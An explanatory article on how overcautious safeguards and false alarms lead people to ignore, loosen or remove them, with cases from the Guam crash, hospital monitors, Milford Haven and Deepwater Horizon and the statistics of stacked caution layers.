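# When overcautious safeguards get removed

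## Caution layers and the cost of false alarms

Many technical systems have safeguards that stop or question actions that might be dangerous. A hospital monitor sounds when a patient's oxygen level drops, and an AI chat model refuses a request that might help someone build a weapon. These safeguards sometimes act when there is no danger, and each false alarm takes a little of someone's time or patience. If this happens often enough, the people who run the system may weaken or remove the safeguard, which can leave them with less protection than a milder one would have given. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined this problem since the 1980s, mostly in aviation and industrial control, and AI developers now face it too.

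At the airport on the Pacific island of Guam, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran a radar program called the minimum safe altitude warning. It alerted air traffic controllers, by sight and sound, when an aircraft sank below a safe height or was about to, so that they could warn the pilots. It also produced a great many nuisance alerts. According to the *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), an exhibit from the National Transportation Safety Board's accident investigation, the FAA prepared new settings in March 1993 that limited the warning to a ring one nautical mile wide, 54 to 55 nautical miles out, leaving almost all of Guam's airspace without coverage. The staff involved reportedly meant this as a stopgap until someone found a better solution, but nobody documented the agreement. The settings took effect in February 1995, and a new software version carried them over in April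 1996.

On August 6, 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, flew into a hill about three miles from the airport. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000). The board found that the probable cause was the captain's poor briefing and flying of the approach and his crew's failure to check him. It named the FAA's deliberate inhibition of the warning as a contributing factor. A working system would have sounded about 64 seconds before impact, which the board considered enough time for the radar controller to alert the tower, the tower to alert the crew and the crew to pull up. The FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) reproduces these conclusions.

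The conclusion about the 64 seconds depends on a judgement about what people would have done, which leaves some room for doubt. A ground proximity warning was working in the cockpit, but the captain did not react properly to it, even after the first officer called for him to abandon the landing. A separate altitude warning appeared on another of the controller's displays about six seconds before impact, but the controller had stopped monitoring the flight and did not notice it.

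The altitude warning was a *caution layer*, meaning any part of a system that can stop, delay, question or warn about an action for safety's sake. The FAA was its *operator*, the person or organisation that runs a system and can change its settings, as opposed to the developer who built it. A *false block*, or false positive, is a harmless action or request that a caution layer stops or flags, so every nuisance alert at Guam was a false block. A *miss*, or false negative, is a dangerous action or request that the layer lets through.

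### Four responses to too much caution

The FAA restored the Guam warning seventeen days after the crash, with settings adjusted to reduce excess alarms. It still averaged 18 nuisance alerts a day, and the staff kept working on them. Adjusting the settings this way is *loosening*, which means making a caution layer trigger less often while keeping it in place. The earlier change was *stripping*, which means removing or disabling a caution layer altogether. The program kept running after 1995, but it covered almost nothing.

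People who cannot change the settings can leave the layer on but ignore it. They can also move to a system with fewer safeguards, which is *switching*. Somebody annoyed by one chat model's refusals, for example, can open another within a minute. Several responses can occur together. Nurses in a children's high-dependency unit ignored beeping monitors, moved the alarm thresholds and turned alarms off, according to *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi*.

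Some responses leave more protection in place than others. A nurse who ignores most alarms may still look up at one that lasts unusually long. A loosened layer still catches the most obvious dangers, provided the operator has moved the threshold sensibly. A user who switches systems loses every safeguard in the old one, including those that never gave any trouble. People can also easily forget that a layer has been stripped out. A July 1995 evaluation of the Guam facility noted that the warning was inhibited, but no one acted on it. The evaluation also mentioned a notice to pilots that investigators could not find. After the crash, the FAA sent aircraft to test the warning at 23 other sites and found an inhibited area in Florence, South Carolina, that it had not known about.

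A safeguard's *removal rate* is the share of users or operators who remove it or switch away from it. The rate doesn't count people who keep the safeguard but ignore it, so a safeguard can have a removal rate of zero and still protect nobody.

### How many alarms are real

How often a caution layer is right depends heavily on how rare the danger is. Let p be the fraction of cases that are dangerous, t the detection rate (the fraction of dangerous cases that the layer catches) and f the false-block rate (the fraction of harmless cases that it stops or flags). Real alarms then make up p·t of all cases and false alarms (1 − p)·f, which gives

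share of alarms that are real = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

Statisticians call the share of alarms that are real the positive predictive value. Suppose one case in a thousand is dangerous (p = 0.001), and the layer catches 95% of dangerous cases (t = 0.95) and flags 5% of harmless ones (f = 0.05). Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are dangerous, and the layer catches 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless cases. Of the 5,090 alarms, 95 are real, or about 2%.

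A layer that caught every danger would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 1.9% to 2.0%. To make half of the alarms real, the designer would have to cut the false-block rate from 5% to about 0.1%. If one case in ten were dangerous, about two thirds of the original layer's alarms would be real.

Most warning systems turn a continuous signal into a yes or a no, so someone has to choose the threshold at which they fire. Ugarov et al. (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, explain that a lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms. Only a better detector can reduce both. Designers of safety systems usually set the threshold very low, which *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls the fail-safe approach. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, point out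 that these designers typically assume a miss is worse than a false alarm.

That assumption is often correct for a single case. Even an alarm with a 2% chance of being real deserves an answer if a miss would do more than about 53 times as much harm as a needless response, as a plane crash certainly would. But the calculation holds only if people keep answering alarms when 98 in every hundred are false.

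The formula also works only if harmless cases can be counted. A review by the US Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) separates systems that classify items, such as pieces of air cargo, from systems that detect threats without sorting a fixed set of items. For detection systems, it recommends other measures, such as a false alarm rate. Guam's figure of 18 nuisance alerts a day is such a rate, and converting it into f requires deciding what counts as one harmless case.

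### Stacking several layers

Designers often put several caution layers in one system, a practice called *stacking*. Its effect on false blocks and misses depends on how the layers combine.

Commonly, any layer can block a task on its own. Suppose five layers each catch 60% of dangerous tasks and block 4% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, so that one layer's mistake on a task doesn't change the chance that another layer makes one. A dangerous task gets through only if all five layers miss it, which happens with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%. All five let a harmless task pass with probability 0.96⁵, or 81.5%. The stack therefore blocks 18.5% of harmless tasks, although someone reviewing the layers one at a time would see only a 4% rate for each.

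Later layers also catch far fewer dangerous tasks for each harmless task they block. Suppose again that one task in a thousand is dangerous. In 100,000 tasks, the first layer catches 60 of the 100 dangerous ones and blocks about 4,000 harmless ones. Fewer than three dangerous tasks get past the first four layers. The fifth catches one or two of those and blocks roughly another 3,400 harmless tasks.

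Alternatively, designers can require a second layer to confirm the first before the system stops anything, which reduces false blocks but increases misses. With two independent detectors that each have the rates of the earlier example (95% detection, 5% false blocks), false blocks in 100,000 cases fall from 4,995 to about 250, while misses rise from 5 to about 10. The share of alarms that are real rises from under 2% to about 27%. IDA recommends a tiered system to get some use out of a detector that gives frequent false alarms, and a two-stage classifier in a coding agent can work on the same principle.

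Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because layers that share a signal or training examples tend to fail on the same cases. If five layers make identical errors, the stack misses 40% of dangers and blocks 4% of harmless tasks, just as a single layer would, and the other four only add overhead. A confirming layer with identical errors doesn't help either, since it confirms all of the first layer's false blocks.

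Layers can also share one kind of error but not the other. Where any layer can block, the worst combination is layers that miss the same dangers but falsely block different harmless work. The operator then loses 18.5% of harmless work and still lets 40% of dangers through. The opposite is also possible, and layers deliberately designed to have different blind spots can miss fewer dangers than the independent calculation predicts. Finding out which of these holds requires testing all the layers on the same cases, because their separate test scores don't show it.

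### Why people stop responding

Robert Sorkin, a psychologist who worked on hearing and warning signals, titled a 1988 note "Why are people turning off our alarms?" One reason was that pilots often found cockpit alerts intrusive and unpleasant, although designers had meant them to help. Another was false alarms. In 1985, Sorkin and a colleague, Woods, had analysed the person and the alarm as one combined detector. Wickens and Colcombe conclude from that analysis that the combination may outperform an unaided person only when the false-alarm rate is relatively low.

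Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) introduced terms that much of the field still uses. *Use* is voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, so that people stop monitoring properly. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing it, and they say false alarms are a common cause. They argue that this happens because designers often set the balance between false alarms and omissions without considering the base rate of the danger, the p in the formula. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with it, which they argue can promote both misuse and disuse.

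Ignoring a caution layer and removing it are both forms of disuse. An accurate layer that rarely raises alarms can instead lead to misuse, because people come to rely on it too much.

People who have heard many false alarms answer the next alarm more slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Alarm fatigue*, a closely related term common in hospitals, means a slower or weaker response to alarms after many that needed no action. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of real alarms. This is an odd strategy if the aim is to be right as often as possible. When a quarter of alarms are real and nothing distinguishes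 them from the rest, ignoring every alarm is correct 75% of the time, while answering a random quarter is correct only 62.5% of the time.

The most detailed test is *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), which reports four experiments with a total of 256 participants. In a simulated chemical plant, participants worked out supply orders while an alarm system judged the quality of passing containers. The system caught 80% of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers kept those rates fixed and varied only the share of containers that were bad, from about 5% to about 82%, which raised the share of alarms that were real from 10% to 90%. All participants had a training block with feedback and then saw the system's actual record, so they didn't have to guess how reliable it was.

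In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check whether an alarm was real. By the second block of trials, they answered about 16% of alarms when 10% were real, and nearly all when 70% or 90% were real. Of the 35 students in groups where at most half the alarms were real, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. Manzey and colleagues call ignoring the alarms rational. It was rational under their rules, because students lost two points for either a miss or a false alarm, and those who ignored alarms had more time for the supply orders, but in a real plant a miss usually does far more harm than a false alarm.

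The second experiment let 80 new participants check the raw data before deciding, which took about eight seconds each time. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even where nine alarms in ten were false, most people checked nearly all of them, and they made the correct decision on 98% of alarms. Checking took time from their other work, and in the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were real, participants completed about 61 supply orders on average, compared with about 75 in the first experiment.

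In the third experiment, raising the checking time to 14 seconds made little difference. Adding another task in the fourth experiment had a larger effect. Participants with three tasks ignored most alarms when only 10% were real, and three of the twelve people in that group ignored more than 90% of them. They still had the option to check every alarm but were too busy to use it.

When staff cannot check alarms and most alarms are false, Manzey and colleagues advise organisations to require a response to every alarm rather than leave the decision to the person. Airlines already do this with the cockpit system that warns of a collision with another aircraft. They also suggest alarms that indicate how likely the danger is. Neither proposal reduces the number of false blocks. Requiring a response to every alarm may well increase the pressure to remove the layer, but the experiments cannot show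 whether it does, because participants could not turn the alarms off. The participants were also students in short sessions with a few euros at stake, and they faced dangers far more often than people in most workplaces do.

Evidence from actual work is less clear-cut. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined 495 alerts that warned US air traffic controllers of a possible mid-air conflict, and found that 45% were false. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that nobody responded to, as the cry-wolf account predicts, but Wickens and colleagues found no sign that controllers there neglected real alerts or reacted to them late. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert went off.

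This fits the laboratory results better than it first appears to. Controllers can see the traffic for themselves, so they can check the alerts, and being able to check nearly abolished the effect in the second experiment. Their alerts were also fairly reliable. The false share ranged from 28% to 58%, so at least 42% were real even at worst. In a 1995 experiment by Getty and others, which Manzey and colleagues summarise, people responded quickly when at least 39% of the alarms were real and clearly more slowly when 25% were. The controllers' alerts stayed above the range where responses slowed, while a layer with 2% real alarms is far below 25%.

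Studies of car drivers have produced conflicting results on whether false alarms reduce compliance with warnings. In an experiment from *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, participants ignored warning sounds in both the high-reliability and the low-reliability condition. Some of the earlier simulator studies it reviews found that false alarms reduced compliance, while others found that compliance was about the same whatever the false-alarm rate. One found that false alarms had an advantage, because drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system suffered less when it missed a hazard.

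## Hospital monitor alarms

A bedside monitor in an intensive care unit tracks a patient's heart rhythm through electrodes on the chest. It usually also tracks breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation (the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen). Each measurement has a low and a high limit, and an alarm goes off when a reading stays outside them for a few seconds. The monitor's software also checks for dangerous patterns in the heartbeat, and technical alarms signal faults such as a loose electrode. The most urgent alarms beep until someone silences them. Less urgent ones beep once or twice, and many only display a line of text.

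The manufacturer supplies default alarm limits, which the hospital can change for a whole unit and a nurse can adjust for one patient. Nurses often leave the defaults in place, as *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) found at the University of California, San Francisco. One patient there had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and an average heart rate of 130 to 135 beats a minute. The hospital's default upper limit was 130. Over six days the monitor produced 15,433 alarms for a high heart rate and 15,296 for the atrial fibrillation, or about 211 an hour. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and reduced the atrial fibrillation alarm to a text message.

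Default alarm limits can be poorly suited to a whole group of patients. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026) counted 565,413 alarms from 49 babies in a Nairobi newborn unit, and 87% of the alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. The default oxygen limits were 85% and 96%, and half of all readings fell outside them, almost always above the upper limit. The study protocol recommended disabling the upper limit for babies who were not receiving extra oxygen, but staff did not do so consistently.

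### A month of alarms in San Francisco

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the 77 beds in UCSF's five adult intensive care units in March 2013. The 461 patients treated there set off 2,558,760 alarms. About 1.15 million were for heart rhythm, 0.61 million were for measurements outside their limits and 0.79 million were technical. The hospital had already set most of these to appear only as text messages, but 381,560 still made a sound, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day.

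Four nurse scientists then judged all 12,671 alarms of six heart-rhythm types that the hospital considered important enough to be audible, and found that 88.8% were false. They looked at seven electrical views of the heart, called leads, and any blood pressure and oxygen traces. They counted an alarm for a stopped heart as false, for example, if a heartbeat was visible on any lead or if the patient's arterial pressure had not dropped. Two judges working separately agreed on 95% of a random sample of 300 alarms.

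| Alarm | What the monitor detects | Alarms | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Chaotic electrical activity with no proper beats | 158 | 32.3% |
| Asystole | No heartbeat for about five or six seconds | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Six or more beats in a row from the lower chambers, at 100 a minute or faster | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Pause | No heartbeat for three seconds | 2,239 | 87.7% |
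| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | Six or more beats from the lower chambers, at 50 to 100 a minute | 4,361 | 94.8% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | Three or more beats from the lower chambers, at 50 a minute or slower | 1,260 | 96.7% |

One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal on most leads, accounted for 5,725 of these alarms, or 45%. That patient does not explain the result, because even if all 5,725 were false, about 80% of the remaining alarms were false too.

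Many of the real alarms were also of little use. There were 168 real alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding those from a patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Guidelines call for treating ventricular tachycardia in hospital only if it causes symptoms or lasts at least 30 seconds, and only 12 episodes lasted that long. All 12 were life-threatening. They occurred in six patients, five of whom died, including three with do-not-resuscitate orders. Making the monitor wait 30 seconds before it sounds would remove 93% of these alarms, but Drew and colleagues advise against it and suggest ten seconds instead, because by 30 seconds the patient is in cardiac arrest.

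Better detection could have removed many of the false alarms without that trade-off. In 91% of the false asystole alarms, a heartbeat was visible on at least one lead that the monitor was already recording. Poor signal quality, which fresh electrodes might fix, affected only about 9% of false alarms.

The study covers one hospital and one manufacturer's monitors. It also includes only alarms that went off, so it shows what share were real (about 11%) but not how many dangerous events the monitors missed.

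### From nuisance to removal

According to the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, staff respond to so much alarm noise by turning the volume down, turning the alarm off, or setting its limits outside the range that is safe for the patient (*Medical device alarm safety in hospitals*, 2013). A Joint Commission engineer told the Boston Globe that in the early 2000s inspectors sometimes found alarms muffled with gauze and tape (Kowalczyk, *Heart alarm was off; device issues spotlight a growing national problem*, 2010). The practice stopped after an educational campaign in 2005, and manufacturers made new machines harder to turn off, but by 2010 he was seeing the problem return.

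The Joint Commission's database held reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty ended in death and 13 in permanent loss of function. Staff had inappropriately turned alarm signals off in 36 events. Other factors were missing or inadequate alarm systems (30), signals that were not audible in all areas (25) and improper settings (21). An event could have several factors, and the Joint Commission did not state how many of the 36 were fatal. It also warned that most such events are reported voluntarily, that the reports cover a small proportion of what happens, and that they should not be used to judge how often events occur.

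Findings on alarm-related deaths depend heavily on the source. In a smaller set of reports from Pennsylvania, Lacker (2011), in *Physiologic Alarm Management*, found 35 deaths related to monitor alarms between June 2004 and December 2010. Staff had silenced the alarm in only four. In one of these, a nurse had turned off the sound in the patient's room and was relying on a technician who had other duties besides watching the monitors. In 14 of the 35 deaths, the patient was not connected to the monitor, and in six more the patient had gone for a diagnostic test without proper monitoring. Six involved an inadequate response to an alarm that sounded, and in four of those the nurse was busy with another patient.

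The best-documented death after someone switched off an alarm happened at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston in January 2010. *Did you hear an alarm?* (Bryan, Hopkins and Holden, 2012) gives the hospital's own account. An 89-year-old man was recovering from abdominal surgery. His heart's electrical conduction had failed during the operation, and he was due to receive a permanent pacemaker the next day. At about 10:15 a.m., staff found him without a pulse and could not revive him. The alarm for lethal heart rhythms was off at the central station, and so was the volume on his bedside monitor.

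Two less urgent alarms did sound at the central station, one for low oxygen and a prolonged one for a slow heartbeat. Both used the same two beeps. According to the Boston Globe's *Alarm fatigue linked to patient's death at Massachusetts General Hospital* (2010), federal investigators reported that ten nurses on duty could not recall hearing the beeps or seeing the messages on three hallway signs during the roughly 20 minutes in which the patient's heart slowed and stopped. The investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to his death.

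It is less clear that alarm fatigue was why the lethal-rhythm alarm was off. The hospital never found out who had turned it off or when. Its administrators told Kowalczyk they did not believe anyone had turned it off out of annoyance, although that had happened elsewhere. They thought someone might have switched it off in an earlier emergency, meaning only to pause it. The monitoring system was only eight months old, and staff wrongly believed that it would always sound for a lethal rhythm. A message on the screens showed that the alarm was off, but the nurses did not notice it. The case is therefore good evidence that people stop noticing frequent alarms and that a disabled safeguard can go undetected, as one did at Guam, but weak evidence that nuisance alarms drive people to disable safeguards.

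Within a day, the hospital's engineers responded by disabling the alarm off switch on all 1,100 of its heart monitors. They later set a minimum alarm volume, and a hospital team loosened some of the less important default settings to reduce nuisance alarms.

### How often staff turn alarms off

Figures on how common this is differ widely. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025), a review of 32 publications, reports that more than half of nurses disable or silence alarms. This finding appears in a summary table without a percentage or a citation, and the review did not assess the quality of the publications. The claim also groups disabling an alarm, which removes a protection, with silencing one, which is proper use of the monitor if the nurse has checked the patient.

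In *Call for Decision Support for Electrocardiographic Alarm Administration*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,019 neonatal intensive care staff in 99 Chinese hospitals. Of these, 22.6% agreed that nuisance alarms reduce trust in alarms and cause caregivers to turn them off inappropriately. That statement combines two claims and is about caregivers in general, so the figure doesn't show how many of the staff had ever turned an alarm off themselves. Someone in charge at each hospital passed the questionnaire on to staff, which may have encouraged flattering answers. While 92% agreed that clinical staff respond quickly to alarms, 17% said a patient at their institution had been harmed in connection with alarm problems in the previous two years.

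Neither figure is a removal rate, which would require checking how many monitors had alarms off without a good clinical reason. The monitors' logs could help to show this. Staff may well ignore alarms more often than they turn them off, since ignoring them takes no effort and leaves no trace in the settings. One nurse quoted in *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms*, a study of a cardiac intensive care unit, had watched colleagues at the nursing desk "listen to alarms sounding and not respond".

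### Whether loosening helped

After the study, UCSF turned its alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm into a text message, which Drew and colleagues expected to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month. The change was probably very safe, because guidelines advise against treating that rhythm in hospital and none of the 4,361 alarms for it had come with a cardiac or respiratory arrest.

Most limits are harder to judge, because the same reading can be harmless in one patient and an early sign of trouble in another. Drew and colleagues cite an analysis of stored data in which waiting 15 seconds instead of 5 before sounding an oxygen alarm would have cut these alarms by 70%, but the analysis had no information on what would have happened to the patients.

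Boston Medical Center tested looser alarm settings on real patients. It stopped using alarms that reset themselves, which can go off repeatedly without anyone attending to them. Heart rate alarms fell from 62,793 to 3,970 a week, and all audible alarms fell to 9,967 a week, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Monitor adjustments reduce alarm fatigue at Boston hospital*. The researchers reported no harm from missed cardiac events and half as many Code Blues, the hospital's emergency calls for a patient whose heart or breathing has stopped. The hospital later told ECRI, a nonprofit that studies medical device safety, that its medical-surgical telemetry units had had no Code Blues or incident reports since the pilot. Alarm settings alone are unlikely to explain this, since patients' hearts stop for many reasons that no monitor can prevent.

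When Clemenson and Tellson moved the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by about 15% in a children's unit, alarms that needed no action fell by up to 43%. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026) review this study and eight others in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, and report its conclusion that the change did not compromise safety. The reviewers are cautious about the field as a whole. In another of the nine studies, alarms became more frequent after staff tailored the limits to each patient. Few of the studies measured what happened to patients, and none was a large randomised trial across several hospitals.

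In a study of 736 neurological and neurosurgical patients on general wards, staff adjusted the limits and delays of a wireless monitor in four rounds, aiming for two alarms per patient per day, and reduced alarms to 2.3. Aagaard, Aasvang and Meyhoff (2024), in *Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities*, report that the wards had fewer emergency-team calls, intensive-care transfers and unplanned deaths than in the five months before, when they did not have the continuous monitor. Only the fall in emergency calls was statistically significant. The comparison suggests that a monitor with loose limits is better than none, but it cannot show whether loose limits are as safe as tight ones.

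Aagaard and colleagues also give a reason to think that tight limits add little on such wards. Two studies of another wireless system took their limits from a standard early-warning score and measured how often, and for how long, patients crossed them. Neither measure was significantly associated with later serious complications, except for slow breathing in medical patients. If crossing a limit does little to predict who will deteriorate, moving the limit loses little protection, but the monitor also wasn't giving much protection in the first place.

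Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue*, report another recent before-and-after comparison, from a hospital recovery room in China. Nurses set alarm limits 20% to 30% either side of each patient's average and used short delays. Alarm fatigue and alarm-related adverse outcomes both fell. The department trained its staff and reduced noise at the same time, so the new limits may not have caused the improvement.

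### Which studies could have detected harm

Loosening alarm settings could make monitors miss emergencies, which are rare even in intensive care. At UCSF, six of 461 patients had ventricular tachycardia lasting 30 seconds or more. If new settings made the monitors miss one in ten such patients, the five units together would have seen fewer than one extra miss a month. A small study will therefore usually find no harm even if the change is unsafe. As a rule of thumb, when none of n patients comes to harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, which is 1% for 300 patients.

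In a study reviewed by Aagaard and colleagues, a Dutch university hospital compared 2,466 patients from before it introduced continuous monitoring with 2,303 from after. Unplanned intensive-care admissions fell from 3.4% to 2.3%, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant, and deaths did not detectably change. With 736 patients in each group, the same rates would give about 25 admissions against 17, a gap that chance could easily produce. The ward study would therefore have been too small to rule out a moderate increase in transfers or deaths even if it had compared tight limits with loose ones.

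The most suitable design among these studies is a time series, which follows alarms and outcomes over a long period and can separate the effect of a change in settings from a trend already under way. Pater, Sosa and colleagues used this design in *Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications in a paediatric hospital* (2020). According to a summary by Philips (2026), which makes patient monitors, initial alarm notifications fell by 68%, from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day, with no change in emergency-team calls or intensive-care transfers. The study would probably have detected a large rise in either, but it might not have detected a few extra missed emergencies, because most calls and transfers have nothing to do with alarm settings.

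None of these studies reports whether staff switched off fewer alarms afterwards, so they don't show whether loosening alarm settings prevents stripping. The closest evidence comes from an intensive care unit described in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*. New defaults and staff training cut alarms there by about 24%, but nurses' attitudes to alarms and their safety practices did not improve.

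The cut may have been too small for nurses to notice a difference in how often alarms were real. Suppose 11% of a unit's alarms are real, as at UCSF, and loosening removes only false ones. Cutting alarms by 24% raises the real share to about 15%, and cutting them by 43% raises it to about 19%. Both are below the 25% at which people in the Getty experiment responded clearly more slowly. A 68% cut would raise the share to about 35%, close to the 39% at which they still responded quickly. These percentages come from a laboratory and may not apply exactly to nurses, and in practice, loosening also removes some real alarms.

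## Control-room alarms and machine guards

The staff who run a refinery or chemical plant watch it mostly on screens and rely on alarms to alert them to trouble. As in hospitals, many of the alarms need no action. Industrial alarms also tend to come in bursts. When a pump fails, for example, the pressures, flows and temperatures around it drift out of range too, and each can set off its own alarm. Engineers call this an *alarm flood*. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' guidance *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation* defines it as a rate too high for one person to manage, such as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. Every alarm in a flood may be accurate, so alarms can overwhelm staff even when most are real.

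### Eleven minutes at Milford Haven

On July 24, 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco oil refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. An electrical storm had disturbed the plant that morning, and staff tried to keep running a unit that they should have shut down. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, reports that the control system showed a control valve as open when it was closed, and that the screens gave no proper overview of the process.

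HSE's investigators found that the two people at the controls had to deal with 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. At about eight seconds each, as in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, checking them all would have taken 37 minutes. The two operators had 22 minutes between them, even if they spent none of it fixing anything.

HSE concluded that the excessive number of alarms made the staff's response less effective. There were too many to read, so the alarms stopped working as warnings even though nobody had switched them off. HSE also listed poor maintenance and a plant change that nobody had assessed for safety, so fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosion.

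### The alarms on the Deepwater Horizon

Staff on the Deepwater Horizon turned off the rig's general alarm, according to testimony from one of its technicians, Mike Williams. Transocean owned and ran the drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico under contract to BP. On April 20, 2010, gas rose out of the well and exploded, killing 11 people. Three months later, Williams told investigators that he had found the alarm system "inhibited" about a year before the accident. The control panel would still show a problem, but no general alarm would sound across the rig. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010), Williams was told that managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. He said he had complained repeatedly, most recently three days before the explosion.

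The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) repeats testimony that the crew routinely inhibited some detectors for this reason. Transocean disputed that the alarms were off. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*, the company released statements from crew members who had heard alarms, and part of an inspection report from that April which found no gas detectors inhibited "other than units being serviced". The Coast Guard report's executive summary states that a number of gas detectors were bypassed or inoperable at the time of the explosions, but its detailed conclusions say only that some may have been.

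Even if Williams was right, the inhibited detectors probably don't explain why the general alarm was late. The U.S. Coast Guard found that a gas detector set off alarms at three control stations, where someone had to sound the general alarm by hand. The rig's procedures required the officer on watch to do this once two detectors had gone off. On the night of the accident, the bridge crew acknowledged several gas alarms, but the officer did not sound the general alarm until the explosions. "It was a lot to take in," she testified. The investigators thought the number of alarms had probably overwhelmed the bridge crew, much as at Milford Haven.

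It is also unclear how many lives an earlier general alarm would have saved. All 11 people who died were last seen on or near the drill floor or in the mud pump room. The drilling crew already knew that the well was out of control, because they were trying to contain it. An earlier alarm might have done more for people elsewhere on the rig, some of whom were injured in their living quarters. The *Deepwater Horizon Marine Casualty Investigation Report* (2011), by the Maritime Administrator of the Republic of the Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered, attributes the accident to a loss of control of the well. The main causes it identifies are poor well engineering, departures from the approved plan, and a failure to react to several signs of trouble in the well.

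A less famous bypass on the same rig is a clearer example of stripping. The drillers' cabin contained a control panel for the blowout preventer, the set of valves on the seabed that was supposed to seal the well in an emergency. Air pressure inside the panel kept flammable gas away from its electrical parts, and if the pressure dropped, the system cut the power. Opening the panel's doors also lowered the pressure, so the panel would shut down when there was no gas, and someone then had to clear and restart it. The crew had permanently bypassed this protection to avoid the unnecessary shutdowns. A colleague had told the chief electrician that it had been that way for five years and that "the entire fleet runs them in bypass". The reason for removing the safeguard is fairly clear, but it is unclear whether removing it did any harm, because the U.S. Coast Guard could not establish where the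 gas ignited and the panel was only one of several possible places.

Another of the rig's safeguards was designed to rely on the crew. Gas detectors in the engine rooms' air intakes set off an alarm but did not stop the engines, which could ignite gas. There was good reason to be cautious about an automatic shutdown, because the engines powered the thrusters that held the rig over the well. Stopping them for a false alarm could have let the rig drift and damaged its connection to the well. But Transocean had given the crew no training or procedure for deciding when to stop the engines, and nobody stopped them. The Coast Guard thought that an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions in the engine area.

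Switching alarms off may have mattered more at the Pryor Trust gas well in Oklahoma, where a blowout and fire killed five workers in January 2018. The US Chemical Safety Board found that both the day driller and the night driller had turned off the rig's entire alarm system. According to the safety consultancy exida, the board also listed three missing practices as contributing factors: a written policy on alarms, a review of which alarms were needed, and alarm settings that changed with the work under way. Changing the settings is important on a drilling rig because a reading that is normal while the crew pulls pipe out of a well can signal danger while they drill.

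### Target rates and shelving

Three documents set out how a plant should manage its alarms. EEMUA 191 is a guide from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. ISA-18.2 is an American standard that builds on it, and IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), is its international counterpart.

A plant that follows the three documents starts by writing an alarm philosophy, which sets out which conditions need an alarm and how urgent each kind is. Staff then review the existing alarms one by one, a process engineers call rationalisation. They keep an alarm only if someone has to act on it, and they record the required action. Other readings can go on a screen or into a log. Once the new alarms are running, the plant compares their frequency with targets. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* gives typical targets. Companies often copy these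 directly from the three documents, according to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering.

| Measure, for each person at the controls | Target | Level that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | Under 288 | Over 432 |
| Average alarms per ten minutes | 1 to 2 | Over 3 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | Over 10 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 5% |
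| Share of alarms marked high priority | About 5% | Over 15% |
| Share of alarms from the ten most frequent sources | About 5% or less | Over 20% |

Engineers can start with the last row, because a few badly set alarms often cause much of the noise. A single faulty sensor can set off a large share of a plant's alarms, just as one patient in San Francisco set off a large share of the alarms there.

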